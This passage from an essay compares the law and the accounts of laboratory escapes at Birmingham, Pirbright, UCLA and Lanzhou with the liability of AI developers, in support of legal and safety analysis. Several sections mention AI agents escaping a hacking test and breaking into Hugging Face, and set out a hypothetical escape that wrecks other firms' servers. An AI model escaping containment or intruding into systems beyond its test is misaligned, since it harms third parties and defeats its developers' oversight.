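The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group, an expert committee that advised the government, had sent an inspector to the laboratory for half a day in February 1976. The laboratory had no airlock, shower, changing room or double-ended steriliser, which takes in contaminated items on one side of a wall and releases them on the other. The inspector recommended approval anyway, because Bedson had a fine reputation, only a few named people would handle smallpox under his personal supervision, and the department vaccinated its staff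 conscientiously. The committee, of which Bedson was himself a member, agreed. The government approved the laboratory on condition that Bedson ask again if the staff, the facilities or the work changed significantly.

They did change, and Bedson did not ask again. He became head of his department and spent little time in the laboratory. A research student who was not on the list of named people took over much of the experimental work. She told the inquiry that Bedson had never supervised her work with live smallpox virus. The staff estimated that smallpox work had tripled by March 1977. It grew again, perhaps tenfold, after 22 more strains arrived in May 1978. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted fewer laboratories to hold the virus, and Bedson had agreed to stop at the end of the year. The policy was sensible, but the deadline hurried the laboratory's work.

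The WHO also inspected the laboratory, on 4 May 1978. Its inspectors had "considerable reservations" and reported that neither the facilities nor the practices met WHO recommendations. Bedson answered in June that the risks "must be minimal". One reason he gave was that the scale of his work had declined, but it had not. On 1 August the WHO sent him an inspector's opinion that the laboratory should either meet the standard or give up smallpox "at the earliest possible date". Bedson was on holiday and did not read the letter until after Parker had fallen ill.

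On the scale of four states of knowledge, this looks like a clear case of a warning, but the WHO had warned Bedson rather than the university or the government, and he told neither until after the diagnosis. Shooter's team was disturbed that the university seemed to know nothing about the inspection. A court might well have treated Bedson's knowledge as the university's, since the university had put him in charge of safety in that laboratory. Bedson had strong reasons to want the work finished, and there was no independent check on how he handled the warning, because he also chaired the university committee that was supposed to oversee dangerous organisms, and it had not met since February 1977.

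The WHO had less excuse, since it knew that its standards were not being met and let the work continue because the research was valuable and would soon end. A few weeks before the inspection, a WHO official had written to Bedson that the research's expected benefit "far exceeds the minimal risk". An AI developer that tests a dangerous model is likely to reason in the same way. The reasoning is not foolish in itself, but in Birmingham the person estimating the risk had not seen how the staff actually worked.

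### Why the prosecution failed

The Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety regulator, prosecuted the university under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Birmingham magistrates heard the case in October 1979 and dismissed it. They gave no public reasons, so any account of why the prosecution failed is an inference.

The most likely explanation is that expert evidence discredited the theory about the duct. Expert witnesses calculated that for a single virus particle to reach the telephone room, the laboratory would have had to suck up 53,700 litres of infected fluid, which would have taken 20,000 years at the rate it was working. There was also evidence that the gaps around the duct panels appeared after the outbreak, when engineers fumigated the building. If so, the laboratory leaked more when investigators tested it than it had when Parker caught smallpox.

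The university regarded the verdict as proof that it was "in no way at fault". That claims too much, because a court that dismisses a criminal charge decides only that the prosecutor did not prove it. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book on the outbreak by the microbiologist Mark Pallen, leans the other way, writing that the court did not overturn the airborne explanation. The government's 1980 summary, that the escape "remained unexplained", seems fairer than either.

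Pallen offers another explanation, that Parker caught the virus by going into one of the pox laboratories. This would explain the single victim without assuming that air currents carried the virus. But the evidence is thin. It depends on what somebody close to the events implied to Pallen forty years later, and the inquiry had found no sign that Parker ever went in.

In theory, the prosecutor did not need to solve this puzzle. The Act requires employers to avoid endangering people, so exposing somebody to a risk can be an offence even if no harm follows. But whether there was a risk is hard to separate from what caused the harm, because a magistrate who doubts that virus could travel up the duct will also doubt that the duct put anyone upstairs at risk.

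The laboratory had many shortcomings, and several people knew about some of them. To establish that a particular shortcoming caused Parker's death, one has to show that she would probably have lived if it had been corrected. This can be shown for some shortcomings but not for others.

| Shortcoming | Who knew of it before the outbreak | Would putting it right have protected Parker? |
|---|---|---|
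| No airlock, shower or changing room | Bedson, the 1976 inspector and his committee; the WHO knew there was no shower | Possibly, if somebody carried the virus out |
| Open work outside the cabinet; gowns and gloves worn into the outer room | The laboratory's staff | Possibly, by any route, if this was how the virus got loose |
| Gaps around the duct panels | Unclear, if the gaps existed at all | Only if the virus went up the duct |
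| No vaccination for the Anatomy Department | The university, which had decided in 1973 to offer it; the 1976 inspector | Probably, by any route |

The WHO's inspectors did not comment on the ducts, or on the bench work that Shooter's team later criticised. Their warning was a good reason to stop work, but the prosecution's theory did not depend on most of what they warned about. People reading about an accident afterwards can easily mistake earlier complaints for its causes, even if none of them contributed to it.

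The last row of the table is more promising. After an earlier escape in London in 1973, the university decided to offer vaccination to every department in the medical school, but then let the policy lapse. Parker was last vaccinated in 1966. According to Shooter, successful vaccination in the two years before exposure nearly always gives complete protection.

Invented figures show why this matters. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the virus came up the duct, a 30% chance that a colleague carried it, and a 30% chance that Parker went into the laboratory. In a civil claim for negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant's breach more likely than not caused the harm. A claim based only on the unsealed ducts would fail, at 40%. Now suppose there was an 80% chance that Parker would have accepted an offer of vaccination and a 95% chance that it would have protected her. A claim based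 on the lapsed policy would succeed, at 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, without the claimant having to prove how the virus travelled.

Parker's husband received £25,000 in compensation in 1981, after her trade union made a formal claim for damages. A failed prosecution therefore need not prevent a victim's family from being compensated, although the payment does not establish which failing, if any, the university would have conceded.

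Monitoring is the closest equivalent to vaccination in an AI test, because it can catch an escape through a flaw that nobody has found. Somebody suing a developer may therefore do better to argue that monitoring was missing than to try to prove which flaw the agents used. The evidence should also be better, because AI agents, unlike viruses, leave transcripts and network logs, though the developer holds most of them.

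### The drains at Pirbright

In 2007, the Institute for Animal Health, a research body funded largely by the government, shared the Pirbright site with Merial, a private company that made vaccine in buildings it sublet there. Both handled live foot-and-mouth virus, which is harmless to almost all people but spreads very easily among cattle, sheep and pigs.

In early August, vets found the disease on a farm about three miles from the site. The government banned animal movements, and by September it had declared the outbreak over. Days later the disease appeared on two farms near Egham. The World Socialist Web Site (2007) reported that the authorities had killed 940 animals there so far. Iain Anderson's official review counted eight infected farms in all, and put the cost at about £47 million to the government and £100 million to the livestock industry.

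The Health and Safety Executive concluded that the virus had probably leaked from the site's drains into the soil, and that lorries from building work had then carried contaminated mud onto a nearby road. The microbiologist Brian Spratt, who led a separate review for the government, reported that people had worried for years about the ageing pipes. The Institute, Merial and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) had discussed replacing them, but nobody had funded the work.

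Pirbright was a clearer case of knowledge than Birmingham, where the warning went no further than one professor. Several organisations knew that Pirbright's pipes needed replacing, and the virus probably escaped through those pipes. The organisations failed to act because each could reasonably say that another should pay.

The government's position made this worse. It funded the Institute, bought research from it and, through Defra, licensed both occupiers to work with the virus. A regulator may be reluctant to order new drains if its own department might have to pay for them. The World Socialist Web Site, which is openly partisan, took the official reports to imply that the government was ultimately responsible. That is defensible as a political judgement but difficult to turn into a legal claim. The government could have had the drains repaired as funder, customer or regulator, but English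 law does not usually make a funder liable for giving too little or a customer liable for its supplier's accidents, and courts are reluctant to let people sue a regulator for failing to stop somebody else's carelessness.

Nobody appears to have been prosecuted over the 2007 escape, but Pirbright was prosecuted over later breaches that harmed no one. In November 2012 and January 2013 the Institute, by then called the Pirbright Institute, was studying how foot-and-mouth disease passes between cattle through the air. The building's automatic ventilation kept the air pressure low so that air leaked in rather than out, but the airflow would have spoiled the experiments. Staff overrode the system, first with crude manual controls and then by turning part of it off, and the pressure went outside the permitted limits. The Institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches of its licence, although nobody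 had detected any virus outside the site, according to *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures* (2014), published by 6 Pump Court, the prosecuting barrister's chambers.

This case is closer to OpenAI's hacking tests than either of the famous escapes, because the Institute removed a safeguard on purpose and for a respectable scientific reason. The charges concerned how the Institute handled the experiment, not the experiment itself. For example, it had failed to assess the risk properly, write procedures, tell the regulator, or warn staff in the first experiment that the pressure was wrong.

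The case also shows that breaking a condition is much easier to prosecute than causing harm, because nobody had to prove that a virus had travelled through a duct. However, the penalty was small. The court ordered the Institute to pay a little over £72,000 in fines and costs, after allowing for its guilty pleas, charitable status and limited public funding. The maximum fine was £5,000 for each breach, or £40,000 for all eight, so at least £32,000 of the total must have been costs.

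### Which losses count

Even where negligence and causation are clear, a claim may still fail because of the kind of loss the claimant suffered. English courts developed this limit partly through cases involving foot-and-mouth disease and the Pirbright laboratory site.

In *Weller v Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), a firm of auctioneers sued the institute at Pirbright for business lost when two cattle markets in Surrey closed after an outbreak of the disease. The judge, Widgery, assumed for the sake of argument that the institute had carelessly let the virus out. He held that the institute owed a duty of care to owners of cattle in the neighbourhood, because the virus might infect their animals, but not to the auctioneers, who had no property that the virus could damage. The auctioneers' loss was what lawyers call pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow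 from injury to the claimant's own body or property.

The auctioneers' loss was foreseeable, since anyone who studies foot-and-mouth disease knows that an outbreak closes markets. The obstacle to their claim was that, if they could sue, it would be hard to say why others affected by an outbreak could not. Widgery pointed out that an outbreak also leaves hauliers without work, dairymen short of milk and feed merchants short of customers.

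The same problem arose again after 2007, when 14 livestock farmers sued the Institute, Merial and Defra. The authorities had killed infected or suspect animals belonging to seven of them. The other seven had healthy animals but could not move or export them. Mondaq's *Environmental torts and pure economic loss* describes a restricted zone covering the whole of England and a ban on exports to the European Union.

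The first seven farmers did not have to prove their claims. Tugendhat (2009), in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*, a later ruling on legal costs, records that the Institute and Merial paid them the full sum they claimed without admitting liability, even though both thought the figures inflated. Their solicitors had explained that no defendant would admit fault because each believed that, if anybody was liable, it was one of the others. Defra took no part in the settlement. No court therefore decided who should have repaired the drains, the best-documented question in the affair. Other laboratories can learn very little from a settlement of this kind about what care requires.

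The other seven lost in March 2009 without a trial. The fullest summary of the ruling is *D Pride & Partners (a firm) & ors v. Institute for Animal Health & ors* (2009), by Old Square Chambers, whose barristers represented the Institute. The judge assumed that the Institute, Merial or both had negligently let the virus escape through faulty drains. He then had to decide whether these farmers had suffered a kind of loss for which the law gives damages.

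Most of the farmers' losses were plainly economic, such as lost sales and extra feed. But the farmers also argued that the animals themselves had been damaged, because pigs that could not go to slaughter on time grew too fat to fetch a good price, and animals kept in crowded sheds might suffer in health. The judge accepted that some of this might count as physical damage, depending on details he did not yet have, but he refused to recognise a middle category of loss that was "analogous to physical damage".

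The claim still failed because the judge held that the physical losses were too indirect. The animals were never infected. They grew fat because of government restrictions, which affected every livestock farmer in Great Britain, along with hauliers, slaughterhouses and auctioneers. The farmers were no closer to the escape than the auctioneers in *Weller* had been. *D Pride* therefore goes further than *Weller*, since under it a claimant can lose despite showing some physical damage.

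The farmers also sued in private nuisance and under *Rylands v Fletcher*, the rule on dangerous things that escape from land. The judge applied the same limit to both claims, reasoning that a claimant should not be able to avoid it by relabelling the same conduct.

A commentator in FarmingUK's *United Kingdom-Landmark court decision* complained that the judge had put policy ahead of the justice of the case. The complaint has some merit, because the restrictions were an entirely predictable result of an escape and livestock farmers are a limited class. The line between farmers who could claim and those who could not was also rather arbitrary. A farmer whose herd the authorities killed on suspicion could claim for lost profits and even for management time, while a neighbour who kept a healthy herd and lost just as much money got nothing.

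The farmers never found a good way to limit liability to farmers. Any principle that allowed their claims would also have allowed claims from cattle lorry drivers, and probably from the cafés where the drivers eat. A defendant could not estimate or insure against such wide liability. Old Square Chambers was on the winning side, so its praise for the ruling's clarity is to be expected, but the clarity is useful because people can insure their own businesses against interruption more easily than a laboratory can insure everybody's.

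### The same rule after an AI escape

Suppose a British developer carelessly lets its agents escape from a test, and they break into a company that stores data for other firms. They wreck the software on its servers, forcing the company offline for a week. They also destroy the only copy of an engineering firm's designs. An online shop that uses the same service loses no data but cannot take orders, and the shop's courier has nothing to deliver.

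The storage company is in the position of the farmer whose cattle caught the disease. It can try to claim for repairing its servers and for the resulting loss of profit, but it may have to argue that the damage was physical. The judge in *D Pride* described physical damage as tangible harm to the fabric of property, and a server with corrupted software may look unchanged. The claim would be harder still if the agents had only copied files and stolen passwords, because the company's main loss would then be the cost of investigating and cleaning up. Much of what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face was of that kind, though American law has its own rules, and unauthorised access can support claims other than negligence.

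The engineering firm lost its own stored designs, so it has an arguable claim against the developer if a court is willing to treat those designs as property that can be damaged. The online shop lost only sales. Its contract with the storage company does not help it against the developer, because English courts have repeatedly refused damages to businesses that lose money when somebody damages a trading partner's property. The shop may be able to claim from the storage company if the terms of their contract allow it.

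The courier is in the same position as the auctioneers in *Weller*, and its claim would almost certainly fail. So would a claim by any firm that lost money because the government ordered similar services to shut down for a few days in response to the attack, like the livestock farmers' claims in *D Pride*.

This affects how much care a developer has a financial reason to take. Suppose an escape costs the storage company £3 million, the engineering firm £2 million, and everyone else £25 million in lost trade, and that £200,000 of monitoring would have prevented it. If the developer counts the whole £30 million, it should pay for monitoring under Hand's formula once the probability of an escape passes about 0.7%. If it counts only the £5 million that a court might order it to pay, it will wait until the probability reaches 4%. Between those two probabilities, monitoring is worth £200,000 to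 the public but not to the developer. A fine could close the gap, but it would have to be much larger than £5,000 a breach.

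## Two accidents where the missing safeguard was known or easily found: UCLA 2008 and Lanzhou 2019

At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a fatal fire broke out while a research assistant without a lab coat was handling a chemical that catches fire in air. In the Chinese city of Lanzhou, bacteria leaked from a vaccine plant that had used expired disinfectant. There is much less doubt about the causes of these accidents than about those of the Birmingham smallpox case. The missing safeguards were cheap, and anyone who looked could have noticed their absence. It was harder to decide whether a person or an organisation should be held responsible.

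### The fire at UCLA

Sheharbano Sangji was 23. She finished a chemistry degree in May 2008 and in October joined the laboratory of Patrick Harran, a professor who had arrived at UCLA only in July. The fullest account of her death is Brian Baudendistel's *Investigation Report* (2009), written for Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety regulator. Baudendistel was making a case for prosecution, but he included long extracts from interviews with Harran and the university's safety staff, so readers can check many of his conclusions.

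On 29 December 2008 Sangji was working unsupervised with tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites on contact with air. She had run the reaction only once before, on a third of the scale. This time she needed about 160 millilitres and was transferring it in batches of about 53 with a 60-millilitre plastic syringe. Chemists advise filling a syringe no more than halfway with such a liquid, because the plunger becomes unstable near the end of the barrel. Her needle was about two inches long, while the manufacturer recommended one to two feet, so she could not clamp the bottle upright and had to tilt it or lay it on its side. The plunger came out, the liquid spilled over her hands and torso, and her synthetic sweatshirt caught fire. She suffered burns to 43% of her body and died 18 days later.

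### What Harran and the university knew

A university safety officer, Michael Wheatley, had inspected Harran's laboratories on 30 October. He found staff working without eye protection, gloves or lab coats, and wrote in his report that they must wear coats and gloves when handling hazardous materials. Laboratories normally had 30 days to correct such problems, which would have set a deadline more than three weeks before the fire. Harran asked to wait until his group moved to its permanent rooms on another floor, and Wheatley agreed. The delay made some sense for the chemical storage problems Wheatley had also found, because the temporary laboratory was cramped, but staff could have started wearing lab coats before the move.

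Harran told Baudendistel that he had doubted the finding about protective clothing. He understood from a graduate student that Wheatley had said coats were not compulsory, and he remembered Sangji wearing one whenever he saw her. Wheatley's evidence helps Harran a little, since Wheatley had seen only two people without coats and was not sure they were working. But Harran never asked Wheatley what he meant. Harran also visited the laboratory three or four times a day, and researchers there said he knew that people often went without coats.

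Sangji's training was also inadequate. Harran never discussed the dangers of tert-butyllithium with her. He assumed that a senior researcher, Paul Hurley, had taught her to handle it, and did not check. Hurley did not remember giving her any formal training and did not think he had ever read the manufacturer's instructions. He had probably shown her something, because she made many of the mistakes he made in his own work. UCLA offered new graduate students a two-hour safety talk, but it gave no general safety training to Sangji, who was an employee, and no training at all to professors.

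The university knew less about this laboratory than Harran did, but it knew more about laboratories in general. William Peck, who managed its laboratory inspections, had listed the most common violations in 2000, including missing protective equipment, and found the same problems about four years later. He told Baudendistel that his department did not enforce such rules, and that if professors didn't either, nobody did. In the 14 months before Sangji's fire, two other researchers were burned while not wearing lab coats, one of them a week before the fire. When Baudendistel interviewed the researcher burned earlier, in September 2009, the man was at his bench and still not wearing a lab coat.

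On the scale of four states of knowledge, both Harran and the university had a warning about the coats, which the university itself had written. Harran ought to have found out about the gap in training, because a single question to Hurley would have revealed it.

Heeding the warning might not have saved Sangji. A colleague tried to smother the flames with his own lab coat, and the coat burned. Baudendistel concluded that ordinary cotton was "wholly insufficient" for this chemical and that Sangji needed fire-resistant clothing. Wheatley had asked only for lab coats, so Harran could have done everything the inspection required and Sangji might still have died. A cotton coat would at least have put a layer between the liquid and her sweatshirt. But the case that inadequate training caused the accident is stronger, since a properly trained chemist would have used a longer needle, a larger syringe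 and a clamp.

Harran said he had believed cotton was enough. A manufacturer's guide from 2005 already called for flame-retardant clothing, so he ought to have found this out too. Suppose a fire-resistant coat costs $100 and we value a life at $7 million. Under Hand's formula, failing to provide the coat is negligent if it would reduce the wearer's risk of death by more than one in 70,000.

### What prosecutors had to prove

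In May 2009 Cal/OSHA fined UCLA $31,875 for four violations. It classed three as serious but, according to Claims Journal (2012), none as wilful. Another round of citations added $67,720 in fines, which UCLA told LAist it would challenge. In a separate criminal investigation, Baudendistel recommended in December 2009 that both Harran and UCLA be charged with involuntary manslaughter and with felonies under the state's labour code, the Center for Public Integrity (2012) reported.

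In December 2011 the district attorney's office charged Harran with four labour-code felonies and the Regents, the university's governing body, with three, but did not bring the manslaughter charge. The relevant law, *Section 6425* (2011) of the California Labor Code, covers employers and employees with "direction, management, control, or custody" of other workers or of a workplace. Prosecutors had to prove that a defendant covered by the law wilfully violated a safety standard and that the violation caused a worker's death or lasting injury.

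Under California's Penal Code, a person acts "wilfully" if he is willing to do an act or leave something undone, even if he has no wish to break the law or hurt anyone. Prosecutors therefore did not have to show that Harran expected a fire. But it is hard to say that a person willingly left something undone if he sincerely believed that somebody had done it. If Harran really believed that Hurley had trained Sangji, his failure to check looks more like carelessness. The charge over the missing coats was easier to prove, because he had the inspection report and could see what his staff were wearing.

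California had a lesser offence for carelessness. Under the California Labor Code's *Section 6423* (2011), a supervisor who "knowingly or negligently" commits a serious violation is guilty of a misdemeanour, whether or not anyone dies. Together, the two sections roughly follow the scale of knowledge, from negligence up to a wilful violation that kills someone.

The defence had three main replies. The first was that Sangji was a seasoned chemist who had chosen not to wear a coat. This was weak, because her previous employer had thought her too inexperienced to work independently, and the regulations made the employer responsible for requiring suitable clothing. The blogger Chemjobber, who followed the hearings, called the idea a "pernicious myth". The second reply, which Chemjobber found less objectionable, was that nobody had fully explained to Harran his duties as an employer. This has some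 support, since Harran could not confirm that he had received UCLA's safety manual before the fire. But he had already been a professor with his own laboratory in Texas, and the argument does more to implicate the university than to clear him.

Harran's lawyers also argued that Sangji's employer was UCLA, not Harran. Judge George Lomeli rejected this because Harran could hire and fire his staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Criminal case in fatal UCLA lab fire advances* (2013). "The court concludes that he's an employer, period," Lomeli said. Even if Harran had been only an employee, the wording of Section 6425 might have covered him because he directed others. Prosecutors can also charge both the employer and the supervisor. The law firm Fisher Phillips describes a San Francisco case in which a business owner and a foreman both went to jail over the same worker's death.

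### Two agreements and no verdict

The Regents settled first, in July 2012. In the *Prosecution Enforcement Agreement* with the Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office, they accepted responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory and promised not to deny it in public. They also agreed to endow a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name and to follow a detailed safety programme in their chemistry departments for four years. In return, prosecutors dropped the charges, each of which carried a fine of up to $1.5 million, according to UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2011). The university's head of legal affairs still told the Daily Bruin (2012) that the death was "a tragedy but not a crime".

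Prosecutors cited the university's cooperation and safety reforms among their reasons for settling. They also worried that a convicted university could lose research funding and licences, which would harm thousands of students and employees. That concern is humane, but it favours large institutions, because the case against convicting an organisation grows stronger as more people depend on it. A large AI developer could make the same argument about its customers.

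One clause specifies whose knowledge of a breach matters. If an employee broke the agreement, the breach would count against the Regents only if the campus's vice chancellor for research learned of it and failed to start correcting it within 30 days. A rule like this avoids the kind of argument that could arise over whether OpenAI knew what its on-call staff or its incident leaders knew. But it also gives the institution a reason not to tell the vice chancellor about breaches.

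Harran faced up to four and a half years in prison. In June 2014 he reached a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the court would dismiss the charges if he met certain conditions for five years. He did not have to plead guilty. UCLA said the main conditions were that he do 800 hours of community service, teach a summer chemistry course for school-leavers from poor neighbourhoods, talk to new students about laboratory safety, and have no further serious safety violations in his laboratory. He also paid $10,000 to the burn centre that had treated Sangji. Fox News reported that he acknowledged in court that he was "ultimately responsible for the safety of personnel".

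The prosecutor called this the best possible resolution, but Sangji's family objected to it. NBC Los Angeles reported that Lomeli dismissed the case in September 2018, nine months early, over the objections of the district attorney's office. Harran kept his job but lost one professional honour, as Chawla (2015) reported in *UCLA professor Patrick Harran loses nomination as AAAS fellow*.

Almost ten years after the fire, no jury had decided whether anybody had acted wilfully. The two agreements left responsibility undivided, with Harran and the Regents each accepting it for the same laboratory on the same day. That seems about right. Harran was best placed to prevent this fire, because he knew which chemical Sangji was using and how junior she was, while the university was best placed to prevent the next, because it had years of inspection reports and could have trained its professors or closed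 a laboratory. James Gibson, who directed the university's safety department, told Baudendistel that everyone was responsible for correcting such problems, "all the way up to the Chancellor", but he could not recall his department ever shutting a laboratory.

### The leak in Lanzhou

The Lanzhou plant belonged to China Animal Husbandry, a state-owned company, and made vaccines against brucellosis, a bacterial disease of livestock. In people, it causes fever, fatigue and joint pain, and can become chronic if treated late. The provincial health commission found that the plant used expired disinfectant in July and August 2019. The South China Morning Post's *200 Chinese academics catch brucella infection from vaccine factory’s pollution, investigators say* reported that this had left live bacteria in the plant's waste gas, which drifted downwind to the Lanzhou Veterinary Research Institute.

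Nobody outside the plant knew about the leak until 28 November, when two students at the institute tested positive. According to *A systematic analysis of and recommendations for public health events involving brucellosis*, health officials had tested 671 students and staff by 25 December and found antibodies in 181, only one of whom had symptoms. Thirteen people from a distant province who had worked at the institute in August also tested positive, which helps date the leak.

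Nearby residents waited much longer for answers. Caixin Global (2020) reported in September that more than 10,000 people lived within a kilometre of the plant and that doctors had formally diagnosed few of those infected. One shopkeeper spent nearly six months in pain before her diagnosis, which came too late for the most effective treatment. The day after the report, the city's health authority announced 3,245 confirmed infections. By 30 November it had counted 10,528 cases among 68,571 people tested, or about 15%, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. No deaths were reported.

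The paper that describes the institute's outbreak treats the 10,528 as people with antibodies, which show exposure to the bacteria but not illness. The disinfectant caused the shopkeeper's infection, but slow testing and disclosure by the local authorities, a separate failure from the plant's, made its effects worse.

The penalties were mostly administrative. China's National Health Commission (2020) announced that the factory had lost its licence to make the vaccine and had closed that production department, while 11 public hospitals offered free examinations and treatment. DW dates the loss of the licence to January 2020 and the company's apology to February. It cites a state newspaper's report that the authorities had held eight people "accountable". Science Times (2020), a weaker source, quotes a local official who said that those responsible had received warnings or lost their jobs.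 None of these accounts identifies the eight or explains what each had done.

The company also paid compensation. Sixth Tone's *Lanzhou Brucellosis Patients to Receive Payouts From Factory* described a plan that divided patients into four groups by how ill they were and offered them from thousands to tens of thousands of yuan (10,000 yuan was then about $1,500). Caixin Global (2020) reported that a revised plan in place by December made the plant directly responsible for residents' lifelong health care. If the plant keeps that promise, it could be worth far more than the cash to a chronically ill patient. By December, 3,244 people had signed agreements, fewer than a third of those who had tested positive.

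The plant should have known that its disinfectant was useless, since checking an expiry date takes a few seconds. The danger was also already documented. *What risk do Brucella vaccines pose to humans?*, a review of the medical literature, describes a similar outbreak, reported in 1987, at a Spanish vaccine plant where ventilation failed and bacteria spread through the air to 28 of 164 workers. The Lanzhou plant may even have known about its disinfectant. If a manager decided to use up old stock to save money, the plant knowingly gave up the safeguard, and if a technician complained, it had a warning. The published findings explain how the bacteria got out but not who knew about the disinfectant.

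### Employees and strangers

People can accept a risk only if they understand it, and Harran admitted that he had never explained the risk Sangji faced. She had agreed to work in a chemistry laboratory, but not to use the wrong needle and go without a protective coat while moving a liquid that burns in air. The plant's fault was therefore not worse just because Sangji had taken a job that involved dangerous chemicals, while the shopkeeper in Lanzhou had merely lived near a factory.

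The difference matters more for legal remedies. American workers' compensation schemes pay injured employees, or their families, without proof of fault, but in exchange they usually bar negligence suits against the employer. This leaves much of the punishment of careless employers to regulators and prosecutors. Neither the payments nor the bar applies to strangers, and most victims of an escaped AI agent will be strangers. Prosecutors could not have used Section 6425 over the intrusion into Hugging Face even if it had injured someone there, because the section protects only employees.

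The criminal case in Los Angeles left a detailed public record of who had known what, but it took almost a decade, and the payments in the two agreements went to a scholarship and a burn centre rather than to Sangji's family. In Lanzhou, the company began signing compensation agreements little more than a year after the leak, but outsiders learned almost nothing about individual decisions. Someone with a chronic illness may reasonably prefer the Lanzhou outcome, though another vaccine plant trying to avoid the same mistake would learn more from a public record like the one in Los Angeles.

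### Who is the head of the laboratory in an AI company?

Harran could be held personally responsible because he chose the research, hired the staff, ran the laboratory day to day and decided how strictly to apply the safety rules. An AI company usually divides these powers among several people.

Suppose a developer's safety lead reports on 1 March that the company's hacking tests are running without monitoring and asks for a fix within 30 days. The head of research wants to wait for a new computing cluster, and the safety lead agrees. On 30 April a researcher starts a larger test, and the AI agents escape and damage another company's systems.

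The researcher who started the test is in some ways closest to Sangji or Hurley. If that researcher was not told that monitoring was missing, or had no power to turn it on, the comparison with Harran is poor. A senior researcher who designed the test, chose its safeguards and could postpone it would be much more like Harran.

The safety lead resembles Wheatley, who found the problem and then allowed more time to fix it. Whether the lead deserves blame depends on their authority. A lead who can only make recommendations has done most of the job by writing the report, and punishing them for writing it would teach others to write less down. But a lead who can stop a test and agrees to a delay in adding monitoring has decided to let the test run without it.

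The chief executive's position is like that of UCLA's chancellor, whom prosecutors did not charge, although university policy made the chancellor responsible for safety across the campus. A chief executive who has never heard of the gap is hard to hold responsible. But if the safety lead has no power to stop a test, the chief executive probably never granted it. A chief executive who reads the March report and tells the team to carry on is in much the same position as Harran after the inspection.

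The best match in this example is therefore the head of research, who received the warning, asked for the delay and could have ordered monitoring that afternoon. The match need not hold any particular title, so it is more useful to ask who could have stopped the test or restored the safeguard, and what that person knew at the time.

OpenAI has not published enough about its July incident to answer these questions. It is unclear whether the on-call staff who handled the alert of 27 June could have stopped the test themselves, or who accepted their advice. The company's later 30-minute rule for serious alerts makes that authority clearer, but it also makes junior employees responsible for more. That is fair only if they can halt an expensive test without damaging their careers, and if the managers who set the deadlines are also held responsible. Otherwise the blame may fall only on the person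 nearest the machine, as it did when a court convicted the safety driver of an Uber test car that had killed a pedestrian.

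## Containment rules for laboratories and for AI developers

Federal regulations require an American laboratory that keeps anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus to name a Responsible Official, who is in charge of safety and can act for the whole institution. This is one of many duties that apply to a laboratory before anything goes wrong. AI developers have fewer such duties, which makes it harder to prove that one of them was careless. But describing laboratories as strictly regulated and AI companies as unregulated exaggerates the difference somewhat, because much of what looks like laboratory law is official advice or a condition of government funding.

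### Biosafety levels and committees

A manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts laboratory work into four biosafety levels, each adding precautions to the one below. The table follows *Biosafety Levels*, a summary from the US health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), and Oregon State University's summary, *BSL-1 vs BSL-2 Requirements (BMBL 6th Edition)* (2026).

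| Level | Type of microbe | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease consistently in healthy adults, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing, surfaces that are easy to clean, supervision by a trained scientist |
| 2 | Moderately dangerous, such as *Salmonella* | Training in handling pathogens, restricted access during work, self-closing doors, equipment to decontaminate waste |
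| 3 | Can infect people through the air and may kill them, such as tuberculosis bacteria | All experiments inside safety cabinets; air flows into the laboratory from the rest of the building |
| 4 | Life-threatening, with no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on leaving, an isolated zone or separate building |

The right precautions depend on the experiment as well as the microbe. According to ASPR, laboratories assess each procedure by asking how it could expose someone, how likely the exposure is to cause an infection, and how serious the infection would be. These are roughly the P and L of Hand's formula. A proper risk assessment therefore already records much of what a court would want to know after an accident.

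The manual is only advisory, but other rules give parts of it legal force. Institutions that take NIH money and work with genetically engineered material must have a biosafety committee to review the research. Under the current rules, as NIH (2026) summarises them, the committee needs NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level of any project. The institution must report significant accidents within 30 days, and actual or potential exposures at levels 3 and 4 immediately. In August 2026 NIH proposed extending these rules to naturally occurring human pathogens and making institutions post every incident report on a public website. The proposal would also let committees lower the containment level for moderately dangerous microbes without NIH's approval.

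AI developers have no equivalent of the rule on lowering containment. When OpenAI reduced its models' refusals and left out its filters for the ExploitGym test, it did not need permission from anyone outside the company.

### Licences for the most dangerous pathogens

Stricter rules cover "select agents", a government list of pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. These rules are binding whoever pays for the research. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a laboratory cannot hold a listed agent without a certificate of registration. The certificate lasts at most three years and covers only the place, agents and activities it specifies, and the laboratory must get approval before changing any of them. Under such a rule, Bedson could not lawfully have expanded his smallpox work in Birmingham without telling the government.

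The government vets everyone who has access to a listed agent. Some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug, need individual approval. The laboratory must have written plans for safety, security and emergencies, and must hold drills at least once a year. The Responsible Official must arrange annual inspections and make sure staff correct and document any problems. The last requirement would have helped at UCLA, where the safety department found researchers working without lab coats and then let the laboratory delay correcting this.

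A laboratory must also report any release immediately. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 3* defines a release as an exposure at work or an escape beyond the "primary barriers", such as a safety cabinet. An event can therefore count as a release even if the pathogen stays in the building and nobody falls ill. The laboratory must submit a full report of an exposure within seven days, according to the program's *Occupational Health Program*. If a laboratory breaks the rules, the government can suspend its registration, and the work has to stop.

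### Texas A&M University

Texas A&M broke the rule on reporting, and the regulator learned of it only because a watchdog group investigated. In February 2006, a researcher there was infected with *Brucella*, the bacterium that later escaped in Lanzhou, after an accident with an aerosol chamber. In April, the university confirmed that three other workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. CIDRAP's *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* reports that the watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, obtained documents about both incidents in 2007 through freedom-of-information requests. AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007) reports that the CDC then ordered the university to stop work with listed agents.

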